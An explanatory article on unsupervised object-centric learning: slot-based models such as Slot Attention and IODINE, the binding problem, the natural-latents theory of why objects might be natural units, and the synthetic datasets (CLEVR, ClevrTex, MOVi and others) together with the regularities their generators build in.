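# Object-centric representation learning on synthetic multi-object scenes

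## What object-centric learning tries to do

Object-centric learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a neural network to represent a scene as a set of separate vectors (lists of numbers), one for each object. The network learns without labels marking the objects or a list of the kinds of object that might appear. Most of the early research used computer-rendered pictures of simple shapes. The best-known models separate the objects in these pictures almost perfectly by the usual score, but they mostly fail on photographs.

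Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, rendered 100,000 images of simple solids on a grey floor. Each image contains three to ten solids. Each solid is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which gives 96 kinds of object, such as a small red rubber cube or a large blue metal sphere. The renderer also supplies a record of every solid and its position, called the ground truth.

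The simplest way for a network to store this image is as one vector for the whole scene. That vector has to be able to represent about 75 million combinations of five solids drawn from 96 kinds (allowing repeats, ignoring order), as well as the solids' positions on the floor. Alternatively, the network can store five vectors in a shared format, each giving the shape, size, material, colour and position of one solid. A network that can fill in one such vector can fill in five, and in principle it can do so for combinations that never appeared in training.

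One of researchers' main hopes was that a model could reuse what it had learned on new combinations of properties. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, trained a model called IODINE on CLEVR scenes that contained spheres and green objects but no green spheres. When they gave it a scene with a green sphere, IODINE represented it correctly, though they showed this only on an example image and did not measure it. Counting should also get easier, because the number of objects is the number of vectors in use. Comparison should too, because checking whether a cube is the same size as a sphere only requires comparing one property in two vectors. Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR to test questions like these, and found that the question-answering systems of 2016 were weak at comparing objects and at handling unfamiliar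 combinations of attributes.

Another aim is control. Programs that predict physics or play video games often take their list of objects from the simulator or game engine, as Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A robot with a camera would have to build that list from pixels. *Representation Matters* (2020) tried object vectors for robot perception and exploration, and *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) combines them with a planning algorithm that searches through possible moves.

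Several related tasks have similar names. Villa-Vásquez and Pedersoli (2024), in *Unsupervised Object Discovery*, sort them by what the method produces: groups of images showing the same class of object, boxes around objects, pixel-level outlines of objects, or a decomposition of the whole scene into vectors. Object-centric learning is the last of these. It usually produces outlines too, but only because the network has to reconstruct part of the image from each vector.

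### The binding problem

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) make the fullest theoretical case for separate vectors in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. Binding means representing which features belong to the same object. They argue that ordinary networks cannot do this flexibly, and that this explains much of why they generalise worse than people.

In their example, a vector has one entry each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple next to a green pear switches on all four entries, and so does a green apple next to a red pear, so the vector doesn't show which color belongs to which fruit. Giving each object its own block of entries with its own code could avoid this confusion. But then "red" in one block and "red" in another are unrelated numbers, so the network has to learn each separately, and comparing two objects becomes hard.

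Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into three parts. Segregation means separating raw input into objects. Representation means keeping the information about each object separate while describing all objects in a common format. Composition means relating the objects to one another, so that a network can infer, for example, that A is heavier than C given that A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C.

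The simplest way to represent objects separately is with slots, a set of interchangeable vectors that are each meant to hold one object. Some designs instead tie each slot to a location or a category. A slot tied to a location no longer holds its object once the object moves away, and a slot tied to a category cannot represent two objects of that category separately. Fully interchangeable slots avoid both problems, but identical slots that receive identical input would all end up with the same content, so the network needs some way to make them differ. Other schemes have no slots. All objects share one set of features, and each feature carries a tag, such as the timing of a neuron's firing, that marks which object it belongs to.

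Segregation is harder to define, because people don't agree on what an object is. Greff and colleagues set the metaphysics aside and ask what objects are useful for. They describe an object as a unit that is predictable on the inside and largely independent of its surroundings. Their example is a photograph of balloons in front of a forest. If part of a balloon is hidden, you can guess the rest from what is visible, but if a whole balloon is hidden, you can't tell from the forest that it was there. So the balloon makes a good unit on its own, without the trees behind it.

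This account allows more than one correct way to divide a scene. A house is a unit and so is its door, and a stack of chairs can be one object to someone moving it but several to someone counting the chairs. The survey treats these choices as different points on a trade-off between small, reusable units and large units with more internal structure. It also concludes that human labels could never cover so many possible objects, so a network must learn what an object is mostly from the statistics of unlabelled data.

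### Autoencoders, slots and masks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. In supervised training, the loss compares the output with answers that people have supplied, while in unsupervised training it is computed from the data alone.

The usual way to do this for images is with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns an image into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into an image. The reconstruction loss is the difference between the original and the copy, typically the squared difference in colour averaged over all pixels. The numbers in the vector are called latent variables because they are not in the data and the network has to infer them. The vector holds far fewer numbers than the image has pixels,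 so it acts as a bottleneck that forces the network to find a shorter description of the image instead of passing it through unchanged.

Locatello and colleagues replace the single vector with a set of K slots. Their design, Slot Attention, is one that *QASA* (2026) still describes as a mainstream paradigm. The decoder takes each slot on its own and produces two things from it: a full-size picture, and a mask, which is a map saying how far each pixel belongs to that slot. Write *c*ₖ(*i*) for the colour that slot *k* gives to pixel *i*, and *m*ₖ(*i*) for its mask value there. The final image is the weighted sum

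x̂(*i*) = Σₖ *m*ₖ(*i*) · *c*ₖ(*i*), with Σₖ *m*ₖ(*i*) = 1 at every pixel,

and training lowers the average of (x(*i*) − x̂(*i*))², where x is the original image. If slot 3 has taken the blue sphere, its mask is close to 1 on the sphere and close to 0 elsewhere. The ground truth plays no part in training. Researchers bring it in afterwards, to check whether the masks match the solids.

### Why reconstruction alone does not pick out objects

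That loss depends only on the final sum, not on whether each slot represents an object, so any division of the picture scores equally well as long as the slots can reproduce their shares. For example, if seven slots each encode one vertical stripe of the CLEVR image and have enough capacity to describe it, the loss falls to zero. Locatello and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se" and might equally well group colours or regions of space.

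On Tetrominoes, a dataset of small pictures with three block-built shapes each, one of the five training runs ended with the images divided into stripes. Its reconstruction error was clearly higher than that of the other runs, so for this network and these pictures, dividing by object gave lower error, and the striped run had got stuck on a worse solution. This is plausibly because a small slot can describe one evenly coloured shape briefly, whereas a slot for a stripe that crosses three shapes must describe part of each.

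Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, tested the idea directly before training their own object-finding model. They rendered views of a room with up to three coloured objects in sight, and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each view region by region, using regions they supplied rather than ones the network chose. They compared three conditions: a single region covering the entire image; the true regions, which were the floor, sky, two stretches of wall and the objects; and the true regions of another, randomly chosen image. Reconstruction was best with the correct regions, worse with a single region, and worst with the regions from the wrong image.

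So the correct division can lower the loss, and training can push a network that chooses its own regions towards it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the regions need to follow objects or only colour, because each object in these rooms has its own colour and the two kinds of region are nearly the same. Burgess and colleagues compared correct masks with badly misplaced ones, but not with masks that follow colour and ignore objects, which would have been difficult to make in this dataset.

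The preference for objects therefore has to come from the data, the architecture, or both. The architecture contributes a fixed number of small slots and a decoder that handles each slot separately. The data contribute scenes in which each object is simple to describe and gives little information about the others. The preference can disappear when the data change. When Greff and colleagues trained IODINE on photographs, it mostly grouped regions of similar colour.

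### Linear probes and pretrained features

A good mask does not guarantee that the corresponding vector is useful. To find out what a vector contains, researchers often train a linear probe, a tool that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. They freeze the network and train a simple predictor, essentially a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to predict a property such as colour. Because the predictor can compute so little, its success shows that the vector already contained the property in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it.

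Greff and colleagues ran this test on IODINE. A single-layer predictor recovered colour, shape, size and position from the slots with high accuracy, but the results were much poorer with an ordinary single-vector autoencoder. The comparison is not perfectly even, because a single vector offers no obvious way to specify which object a prediction is about, so the experimenters had to order the objects by size, material, shape and position. Avoiding this problem is a large part of the purpose of slots.

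More recent work has changed what the network reconstructs. Much of it relies on the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. This network cuts an image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Each layer then updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others. The network has very little built-in information about images, and at the start of training it has none even about which patches are neighbours.

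Such a network needs a great deal of training data, and self-supervised pretraining lets it learn from unlabelled images by creating a task from the images themselves. The most important example for object-centric learning is DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). DINO uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. It cuts two large crops and several small ones from each photograph and distorts their colours. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Training pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another, so the network has to give similar outputs for a dog's ear and the whole dog. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and two corrections to the teacher's output keep both networks from producing the same output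 for every image.

Caron and colleagues found object boundaries in the attention maps of DINO, a network that was not trained to outline objects. These maps show how heavily the network weights each patch of an image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made from them overlap the true regions by 45.9 per cent, against 27.3 per cent for the same kind of network trained with labels. The task counts two dogs standing together as a single region, so a good score does not show that the network tells them apart. Even so, the finding fits poorly with the view in the binding-problem survey, published a few months earlier, that object-like features in ordinary image networks are best understood as texture detectors.

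*QASA* reports that a method called DINOSAUR trained slots to reconstruct such pretrained features instead of pixels, which works better on real images. This also makes it harder to tell where any grouping comes from, because pretraining on a large photograph collection may already have put much of it into the features.

### Two readings of success

A model may separate the solids in a CLEVR image because objects are how many different learners would divide the scene. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests this explanation. It holds that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself, and that human concepts are roughly these summaries. It also holds that a wide variety of learners, human or artificial, will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

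The competing explanation is that the rendered images contain easy cues. Each object in CLEVR has one colour and one material and stands on a plain floor, so a network that groups similar neighbouring pixels will get most of the objects right without having learned anything about objects. Johnson and colleagues named the dataset partly after Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching it. They took great care to keep such shortcuts out of the questions, but they deliberately made the images simple so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning about the objects rather than recognising them. Object-centric learning research later used the same images to test recognition.

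In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe existing slot methods as overly sensitive to low-level features, at the expense of contours and shapes. They are also proposing a remedy, so independent measurements would be useful. Colour cannot be the only cue, because Locatello and colleagues found that Slot Attention still separates the solids in a greyscale version of CLEVR, where shading and outline remain.

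The two readings partly overlap. Real objects often have a uniform surface because a single process made them, so a cue like shared colour is evidence that regions belong to the same object. The readings lead to different predictions when colour doesn't match object boundaries, as with a cube painted in two colours or two red cylinders that touch. A network that has found objects should still return one cube and two cylinders, while one that has found patches of colour should return two halves of a cube and one red lump.

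## Why physical objects might be natural abstractions, and why they might not

The idea that a network might find objects because they are natural units comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in 2021. The hypothesis claims that most physical systems have short summaries of what matters far away, that everyday concepts are roughly these summaries, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at them. Any of these claims could be false while the others hold. Only observation can settle whether the world has such summaries and whether people use them. Whether different learners arrive at the same summaries is partly a mathematical question, because a theorem could in principle show which learners find which summaries.

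In a gearbox, "far away" means further along the chain of gears. Each gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but only how far it has turned affects a distant gear, because noise along the way obscures the rest. The same seems true of a chair. Someone across the room may need to know where it is and which way it faces, but not how its wood fibres are trembling.

### The two conditions for a natural latent

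*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes this idea. For a system divided into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as separate regions of a gas, a candidate summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Mediation means that the parts are independent of one another once you know Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

If you know the temperature and pressure of a gas, examining the molecules in one corner tells you nothing more about the molecules in the opposite corner.

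Redundancy means that each part is enough on its own to work out Λ:

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every part j.

Here H is the entropy, the average number of bits about Λ you still lack after seeing Xⱼ. The term ε is a small error, which is zero in the exact case. A thermometer gives the same reading in either corner of the gas.

A variable that meets both conditions contains everything the parts share and nothing else. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete record of every molecule satisfies mediation, but it includes many details that the corners don't share. Knowing only whether the temperature is above 50 °C satisfies redundancy while leaving out most of what the corners have in common.

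For systems with many parts, an earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that leaving out any one part makes almost no difference to what you can infer about Λ. One roll of a loaded die does not reveal how the die is loaded, but 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as all of them. Some systems have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a biased coin are independent given the bias, but they are too few to reveal it.

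Wentworth and Lorell start from a worry that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that models can agree on every prediction and still have nothing in common internally. Their main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the parts but explain them with different hidden variables. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable makes the parts independent, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Suppose there are two parts, X₁ and X₂. In Bob's model, information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through his variable. Alice's variable can be worked out from either part alone, so his variable must determine it. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, then Alice's variable determines his too, and the two carry the same information.

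This still holds approximately when the errors are small, because the information Bob's variable leaves out is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For example, suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

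The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for object-centric learning, because Bob's variable may contain far more than Alice's. For example, a perfect copy of an image contains everything the image reveals about each object's position, but copying the image does not identify the objects. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that it has its own vector. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no proof, for why it might be separated in this way. They suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that suffices, and a natural latent is the smallest. A set of small slots is such a system, though theorems about slots need further assumptions.

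### A chair, and then two chairs

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), a companion essay, applies the conditions to a wooden chair. Suppose you mark 1,000 points on its surface. Each point has three coordinates, so the chair's state at any moment is a list of 3,000 numbers. But the chair is rigid, so the position of point *i* is

rᵢ = R sᵢ + c,

where sᵢ is the point's fixed place in the chair's own shape, c is the chair's position and R is its rotation. Position takes three numbers and rotation takes three more. Given the shape, these six numbers, called the pose, fix all 3,000.

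The pose satisfies mediation because, once you know it, only tiny vibrations remain, and you can treat those as independent for most purposes. It doesn't satisfy the strict form of redundancy if the parts are single points, because one point gives only three coordinates and leaves the chair free to turn about that point in any direction. Two points leave it free to spin about the line between them, and a third point off that line fixes the pose. The pose easily satisfies the weaker form, since any 999 of the points give the same pose as all 1,000. It also satisfies the strict form if the parts are chunks of wood, each with a visible position and orientation.

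The chair's shape is another natural latent, over moments instead of places. You can measure the shape at any one moment, and under a simple model the positions at widely separated times have nothing else in common. *The Concepts* suggests that these two facts together make the chair a single thing.

If you add a second chair and move the two separately, the pose of one chair no longer satisfies mediation for all 2,000 points, because two points on the other chair still predict each other. You need both poses, which is twelve numbers. If you bolt the chairs together, their relative pose becomes constant, and six numbers are enough again.

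You can tell that there are two chairs because the points fall into two groups. You can work out six of the twelve numbers from points in one group and the other six from points in the other, and neither group carries information about the other's pose. The weaker form of redundancy would not by itself show that there are two chairs, since you can also recover the full list of twelve numbers after removing any one point.

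This example assigned the points to chairs in advance. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem similarly assumes that the observers already agree on how to divide the world into parts, whereas a network given an image has to work out which pixels belong to the same object. *The Concepts* acknowledges a related problem. If "dog" means whatever dogs have in common, you need to know which animals are dogs before you can find what they have in common.

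According to the essay, this is the ordinary circularity of clustering. A standard algorithm guesses the groups, estimates each group's properties, reassigns every item to the group it fits best, and repeats. It usually settles on one of a few answers. With the chairs, you would guess a grouping, fit a motion to each group, and move any point that fits the other motion better.

A commenter on the essay objected that clustering doesn't remove the circularity, because someone must still choose which properties to cluster on, and choosing fur and bark presupposes some idea of a dog. The reply repeated the essay's point that the choice hardly matters for a natural category. Clustering by genome gives the same dogs as clustering by face and fur. This answer is reasonable for dogs, but it creates a difficulty for anyone using CLEVR to find out what a network has learned.

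### Why a CLEVR picture cannot separate colours from objects

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle is enough to tell you its colour. Applying both conditions to a CLEVR picture is an inference from their definitions, not a result they report.

If we divide the image of a red rubber cube into 25 small patches, the pixel values in each patch depend on the cube's colour, the light falling there and a little noise. Once we know the cube's colour and the lighting, knowing the colours in one patch doesn't help us predict those in another, so mediation holds. We can identify the red from any single patch, so redundancy holds too. The cube's colour is therefore a natural latent over the colours of the patches, with the lighting taken as background knowledge, which *The Concepts* explicitly allows.

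The object itself, described as a large red rubber cube at a certain place and angle, is another candidate. The renderer can produce every patch from this description and the lighting, so given both, the patches share no further information. With any one patch covered, the others still give almost the whole description. The object therefore also passes, under the weaker form of redundancy.

An object and its colour are different variables. The colour leaves out the outline, and the left edge of a cube helps you predict where the right edge will be. A vector that stored only "red" could not redraw the cube. But both variables belong to the same set of pixels, because each solid has one colour and one material. A network that groups pixels by colour would therefore produce nearly the same masks as one that groups them by object, and comparing those masks with the ground truth would give both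 networks nearly the same score.

Colour alone can't separate solids that share a colour. CLEVR has eight colours, so a scene with nine or ten solids must repeat at least one. If the colours are independent and equally likely, about four in five scenes with five solids contain a repeat. But a network can usually separate two red solids by their positions. Grouping by colour and nearness together fails only where solids that look alike touch or overlap in the image. Slot Attention still works on greyscale images, which weaken the colour cue without removing it, since each solid still has a fairly even brightness against the floor.

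A CLEVR solid is a clear natural unit because its colour, material, outline and position all distinguish the same object. This also means a network can succeed by using only one of these properties. A network that does so isn't making a mistake, because an isolated patch of one colour in CLEVR is an object.

### What should happen when the cues disagree

Suppose every solid and the floor are covered in random black and white blotches. You can't predict a blotch's colour from its neighbour's, so colour is a natural latent only within each blotch. A network that groups by colour should break each solid into pieces, or put black blotches from several solids into one slot. All the blotches on a cube still share its pose and outline, so a network that finds objects should return one mask for the whole cube.

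There are two ways to run this test. The first is to give the patterned scenes to a network trained on ordinary CLEVR, which shows what that network learned. Failure would be unsurprising, since colour was a good guide in its training. The second is to train a new network on patterned scenes, which shows whether the method can find objects when colour is no help. Failure here would be more serious but still not conclusive, because random blotches take many numbers to describe. A small slot might fail to hold them even if the network could tell which pixels belonged together. A fair test would therefore also vary how much a slot can store.

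Camouflage removes the outline as well. If a cube's pattern blends perfectly into the floor, with no visible shadow or shading, the cube is still a physical object with a pose, but nobody can work out that pose from the picture. Failing to find the cube is therefore not evidence for or against either explanation. The informative cases are those with partial camouflage, where the colours match but a shadow or part of an edge is still visible. People use such partial cues well. For example, they easily see two overlapping leaves as separate even where the brightness barely changes along part of the boundary.

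When the hidden cube moves, the blotches on it shift together while the floor stays still, and the six numbers of the cube's pose account for all of their motion. Grouping by colour should fail as badly as before, but a network that can use several frames and is designed to find objects should now find the cube. *Unsupervised Discovery of 3D Physical Objects from Video* (Du, Smith and colleagues, 2020) also contrasts dividing a scene by appearance with using motion and physical interactions.

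Shared motion, like shared colour, is only a cue. A shadow sliding across a wall moves as one piece, and so do two boxes on the same cart. A network that groups pixels by velocity could therefore have learned as little about objects as one that groups them by colour. Motion arguably deserves more weight because it is closer to what makes something a single body. Bolting two chairs together so that they always move as one gives them a single pose, while painting them the same colour leaves them separate. The most convincing result would be a network that identified the same cube from whichever cue the scene offered.

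### Noses, riders and branches

A more basic objection arose in the 1970s, when computer vision researchers tried to divide images into meaningful regions and could not say what the regions should be. Is a nose an object? Is a head, if it is attached to a body? A man on a horse might be one object or two, and a tree might be one object or a collection of branches and leaves. Any of these can be an object if you think of it that way.

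Natural latents capture structure at several levels better than a single list of objects would. *The Concepts* describes two pistons of gas pushing against each other. Pressure is the same in both, so it is a natural latent across the pair, while temperature and density are shared only within each piston. Similarly, a horse and rider share a path across the field, but each has its own posture. On this view, a learner's needs determine which of the available levels it uses. The essay compares this to choosing books from a shelf that the environment has stocked, where two people may choose different books but only from those on the shelf.

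That reply preserves the hypothesis but makes it harder to test. A network may find a natural unit, such as a branch, and still lose points because the annotator marked the whole tree. This problem does not show up in CLEVR because its solids have no separately moving parts.

Feldman (2003), in *What is a visual object?*, goes further and argues that no physical property defines objects, because they depend on how the perceiver organises the scene. Every grouping cue has counterexamples. For instance, two crossed sticks form one connected region, but people see two sticks. Feldman describes a scene as a tree of groups within groups, held together by regularities such as lying along one line, running parallel or touching. The tree has a joint where two groups have no special relation to each other, and each regular group hanging from a joint is an object. Something can also be partly an object,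 like a mug's handle, which is strongly organised within itself and less strongly tied to the rest of the mug. In his laboratory's experiments, people's advantage in comparing features within one object grew with the difference between these two strengths.

One of Feldman's examples is a grid of dots that you can see as rows or as columns, with different objects in each case. He thinks chairs and pencils are the same in principle, only more stable. Someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis would explain that stability by saying that pushing one leg of a chair moves the other legs, however anyone looks at it. That seems right for chairs. But a network trained on still pictures gets no examples of chairs being pushed, so Feldman's argument is stronger there. The objects such a network finds depend largely on which regularities it can encode using little capacity. If a slot needs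 little capacity to encode an even colour and a lot to encode a pattern, the network's objects will be evenly coloured regions.

Philosophers also disagree about which collections of matter make up an object. Some hold that any collection does, including your left shoe together with the Eiffel Tower. Others hold that there are no chairs, only particles arranged in the shape of chairs. The hypothesis doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that some collections are much more useful to track than others. A learner gains nothing by tracking your shoe and the tower as a pair, even if they compose an object, because they share no motion. The particles of a chair are useful to track together because they share a pose, whether or not there is also a chair.

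### From the theorems to real learners

Wentworth and Lorell's proof applies to ideal observers who already make identical predictions. Two real networks trained on a limited set of images will not agree exactly, and the proof does not show that training leads either of them to a natural latent. Comparisons of ordinary networks have found both shared and idiosyncratic features, and even the shared ones need not be natural latents.

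A variable can also meet the two conditions without being short or interesting. *The Concepts* opens with Alice drawing random green and purple lines, and Bob copying only the green ones before adding purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two drawings, although they are arbitrary. The shared properties of dogs are also a natural latent, and they include a typical dog genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which no one has memorised. The essay calls it an open question why people find it useful to organise their thinking around a variable whose value they don't know. If the conditions are this easy to meet, it is less surprising that a patch of red meets them.

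Approximation also causes problems. In *The Math*, the guaranteed error grows with the number of parts, so a bound over hundreds of small patches may be too loose to be useful. Treating the two halves of the system as the parts gives a tighter bound. Much of the world is also only roughly rigid, or not rigid at all. The water in a glass has no pose of its own, a cloud keeps no fixed shape, and a heap of sand keeps its shape only until somebody disturbs it. *The Concepts* considers a gas cooled until it solidifies, when position, orientation and shape replace temperature and pressure as the natural latents.

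Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, since they expect the idea of a single rigid object to become less useful as its assumptions fail. People seem to agree, since we say "a chair" but "some water". Clothing, foliage and moving bodies fall between rigid objects and fluids. Nearby points on a sleeve move together but distant ones hardly do, so the six numbers that give a rigid object's position and orientation can't describe it, and it is unclear where one unit should end. Such things are common in photographs, but every object in CLEVR is rigid.

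## The synthetic datasets and what their makers built in

The script that generates CLEVR's scenes makes the solids rigid, evenly coloured and separate from one another. Similar scripts produced every dataset below, so anyone can look up the choices behind the regularities in the images.

### How a script makes a scene

*CLEVR Image Generation*, the documentation for the CLEVR script, describes how the script builds a scene. The script loads a base scene with a ground plane, a camera and several lights, then shifts the camera and lights by random amounts. It adds a random number of solids, from three to ten, one at a time, each with a random shape, size, colour, material and position.

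In CLEVR, the centre of each new solid must be a minimum distance from the centre of every other solid, and the two must also differ by a margin both from left to right and from front to back. The margin is there to keep answers clear when CLEVR's questions ask what is "left of" or "behind" something, not to help with finding objects. If the script finds no room for a solid after a set number of attempts, it deletes all the solids and starts placing again.

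The script then checks that every solid is visible. It gives each one a unique colour, renders the scene without lighting or shading, and counts the pixels of each colour. A solid passes if it covers at least 100 of the image's 76,800 pixels, so it can be almost entirely hidden behind another and still count as an object.

Once the scene passes the visibility check, the script renders the real image, which takes about four seconds on a graphics card of the time. It also saves a ground-truth file listing each solid's position and attributes. The flat-coloured picture from the visibility check shows which pixels belong to which solid, but the script writes it only to a temporary file, so researchers who wanted masks had to adapt the code.

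In these datasets, then, an object is an item that the script placed. Nobody looked at the pictures and decided what was in them.

### Sprites, rooms and stacked blocks

*Multi-Object Datasets* (Kabra, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) provides several datasets with object masks, including those used for MONet and IODINE. The simplest is Multi-dSprites, whose images show flat ovals, hearts and squares scattered over a plain background, sometimes overlapping. The shapes come from dSprites, an older set of single-shape images. *dSprites dataset* (Matthey, 2024) lists the five properties that vary across those images: 3 shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations, for 737,280 combinations in total.

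Multi-dSprites has three versions, each with a million images. One has two or three white shapes on a black background, another has two to five coloured shapes on a random shade of grey, and the third has one to four coloured shapes on a random colour. In the white version, colour separates the shapes from the background but not from each other, so when two overlap, only their combined outline shows that there are two.

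Tetrominoes consists of 35×35-pixel images, each with three Tetris-like pieces. The pieces come in six colours and 17 combinations of shape and orientation. Objects Room has a million training scenes, each showing up to three solids in a room with coloured walls. Its three test sets have about a thousand images each: empty rooms, rooms with six objects, and rooms where four to six objects all have the same colour. The last set is an early controlled test of how much models rely on colour to separate objects.

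Kabra and colleagues rendered new CLEVR images with masks instead of using the images Johnson and colleagues released. Many researchers train on CLEVR6, the subset of scenes with at most six objects, and keep the more crowded scenes for testing. The script chooses each number of objects from three to ten with equal probability, so CLEVR6 should contain about half of the images.

ShapeStacks differs from all of these because its objects touch. Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021), in *ClevrTex*, describe it as 310,000 images of stacks of two to six solid-coloured blocks, with 25 different backgrounds. The labels include whether each stack is stable.

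### What a learner could use instead of objects

A learner can use at least six regularities in CLEVR, and most of them require no notion of an object. The most obvious is that each solid has a single colour. Cubes, spheres and cylinders also have convex outlines (ones without dents), so a compact blob is a good guess for an object. This is not true of hearts and most Tetris pieces, which appear in other datasets. The solids in CLEVR come in only two sizes, so a region much larger than a big solid must be background.

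The background is the same in every image except for lighting and camera position, so a network can store it once in its weights and treat anything that differs from it as an object. The spacing rule keeps the solids from touching, so none is attached to another like a lid on a jar, although one can partly hide another.

A subtler regularity is that the script draws each solid's attributes separately, so one solid's colour doesn't help predict the next solid's. This nearly guarantees the independence expected of objects in the binding-problem survey. Only the spacing rule links one solid to another. In a kitchen, by contrast, a saucer is more likely to be present when there is a cup.

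The solids vary independently, but a network could learn this only from many pictures, because no single picture shows it. This independence therefore fits the natural-abstraction reading better than shared colour does. A network that used it would have learned how the scenes actually vary, but might do worse on pictures of kitchens, where objects don't vary independently.

### ClevrTex and its variants

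Karazija and colleagues built ClevrTex to remove two of these regularities, the uniform colour and the constant background. They followed CLEVR's procedure, again placing three to ten objects in each scene, but added a fourth shape, a monkey's head, because its outline is irregular. Each object and the background get one of 60 materials based on photographs, including brickwork, rock, fabric and forest floor.

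A material changes an object's geometry as well as its colours. The software moves points on the surface in or out, producing shallow relief for some materials and bulges or holes for others. Of the 50,000 images, 40,000 are for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

ClevrTex keeps several of CLEVR's regularities. Each object still has a single material, so a network could group pixels by texture instead of colour. The objects come in three sizes, and the script rejects collisions and still draws the attributes independently. Karazija and colleagues also point out that a future model might memorise the small set of shapes and materials. Even so, every model they tested did much worse on ClevrTex than on CLEVR.

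The variants help to show which change causes the trouble. PlainBG puts textured objects on a plain background like CLEVR's. VarBG puts plain coloured objects on a textured background. GrassBG puts textured objects on the same mossy grass in every scene, which tests whether a network benefits from memorising a complicated background. OOD ("out of distribution") is for testing only and uses 25 new materials and four new shapes: a cone, a torus, a teapot and a twenty-sided solid.

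In the CAMO variant, one material covers everything in the scene, so only lighting, shadows and perspective reveal the objects. The objects are therefore only partly camouflaged, as an informative test requires. CAMO comes with training images, but Karazija and colleagues used it only to test models they had trained on ClevrTex, so their results don't show what the same methods could learn from camouflaged scenes.

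### Moving scenes

*Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source tool that joins a physics simulator to a renderer. A Kubric script can place objects without overlap, give them random velocities, simulate their motion and collisions, and render the result. Besides masks, the tool saves the distance and motion of every pixel, and the mass, friction and collisions of every object.

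The MOVi datasets, made with the Kubric generator, are five sets of short videos, each harder than the one before. MOVi-A has objects like CLEVR's, and MOVi-B adds more shapes and colours. MOVi-C replaces them with 3D scans of household objects in front of real-world backgrounds. Because a scanned object can have several colours and patterns, a model can't reliably pick it out by looking for a region of uniform colour or texture.

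The spacing rule also matters less here, because objects that start apart can collide. The objects are all still rigid, since Kubric did not support soft bodies at its release.

In the video datasets MOVi-A, -B and -C, the objects move while the camera stays still, so whatever moves is probably an object. Motion reveals few of the objects in MOVi-D, where each scene has one to three moving objects and 10 to 20 still ones, according to *SAVi++* (2022), a paper on a video model. MOVi-E has the same mix, but its camera also moves, so still objects and the background shift across the image too.

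Greff and colleagues tested SAVi, an earlier model that had learned from pixel motion. They measured how well it grouped object pixels using FG-ARI, on which 100 is a perfect match to the true grouping and 0 is chance. SAVi scored 47 on MOVi-C and 19 on MOVi-D. The lower score on MOVi-D is consistent with a reliance on motion, but crowding may also have contributed, since MOVi-D scenes have at least as many objects as the most crowded MOVi-C scenes, and usually far more.

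| Dataset | Size | Objects per scene | Objects | Background | Regularities a learner could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-dSprites | 3 versions of 1 million images | 1–5 | Flat ovals, hearts and squares | One flat colour | Uniform colour, compact outline, independent attributes |
| Tetrominoes | 35 × 35 pixel images | 3 | 17 shapes and orientations, 6 colours | Plain | Uniform colour, equal area, fixed number of objects |
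| Objects Room | 1 million training images | Up to 3 (6 in tests) | 4 shapes, 10 colours | Room with coloured walls | Uniform colour, familiar room layout |
| CLEVR | 100,000 images | 3–10 (up to 6 in CLEVR6) | 3 shapes, 8 colours, 2 materials, 2 sizes | One grey backdrop | Uniform colour, convex outline, similar size, constant background, independent attributes, no contact |
| ShapeStacks | 310,000 images | 2–6 | 4 shapes, 5 colours | 25 simple backgrounds | Uniform colour, stacked arrangement |
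| ClevrTex | 50,000 images | 3–10 | 4 shapes, 60 materials, 3 sizes | 60 materials | One material per object, similar size, independent attributes, no contact |
| PlainBG | 20,000 images | 3–10 | As ClevrTex | Plain | As ClevrTex, plus constant background |
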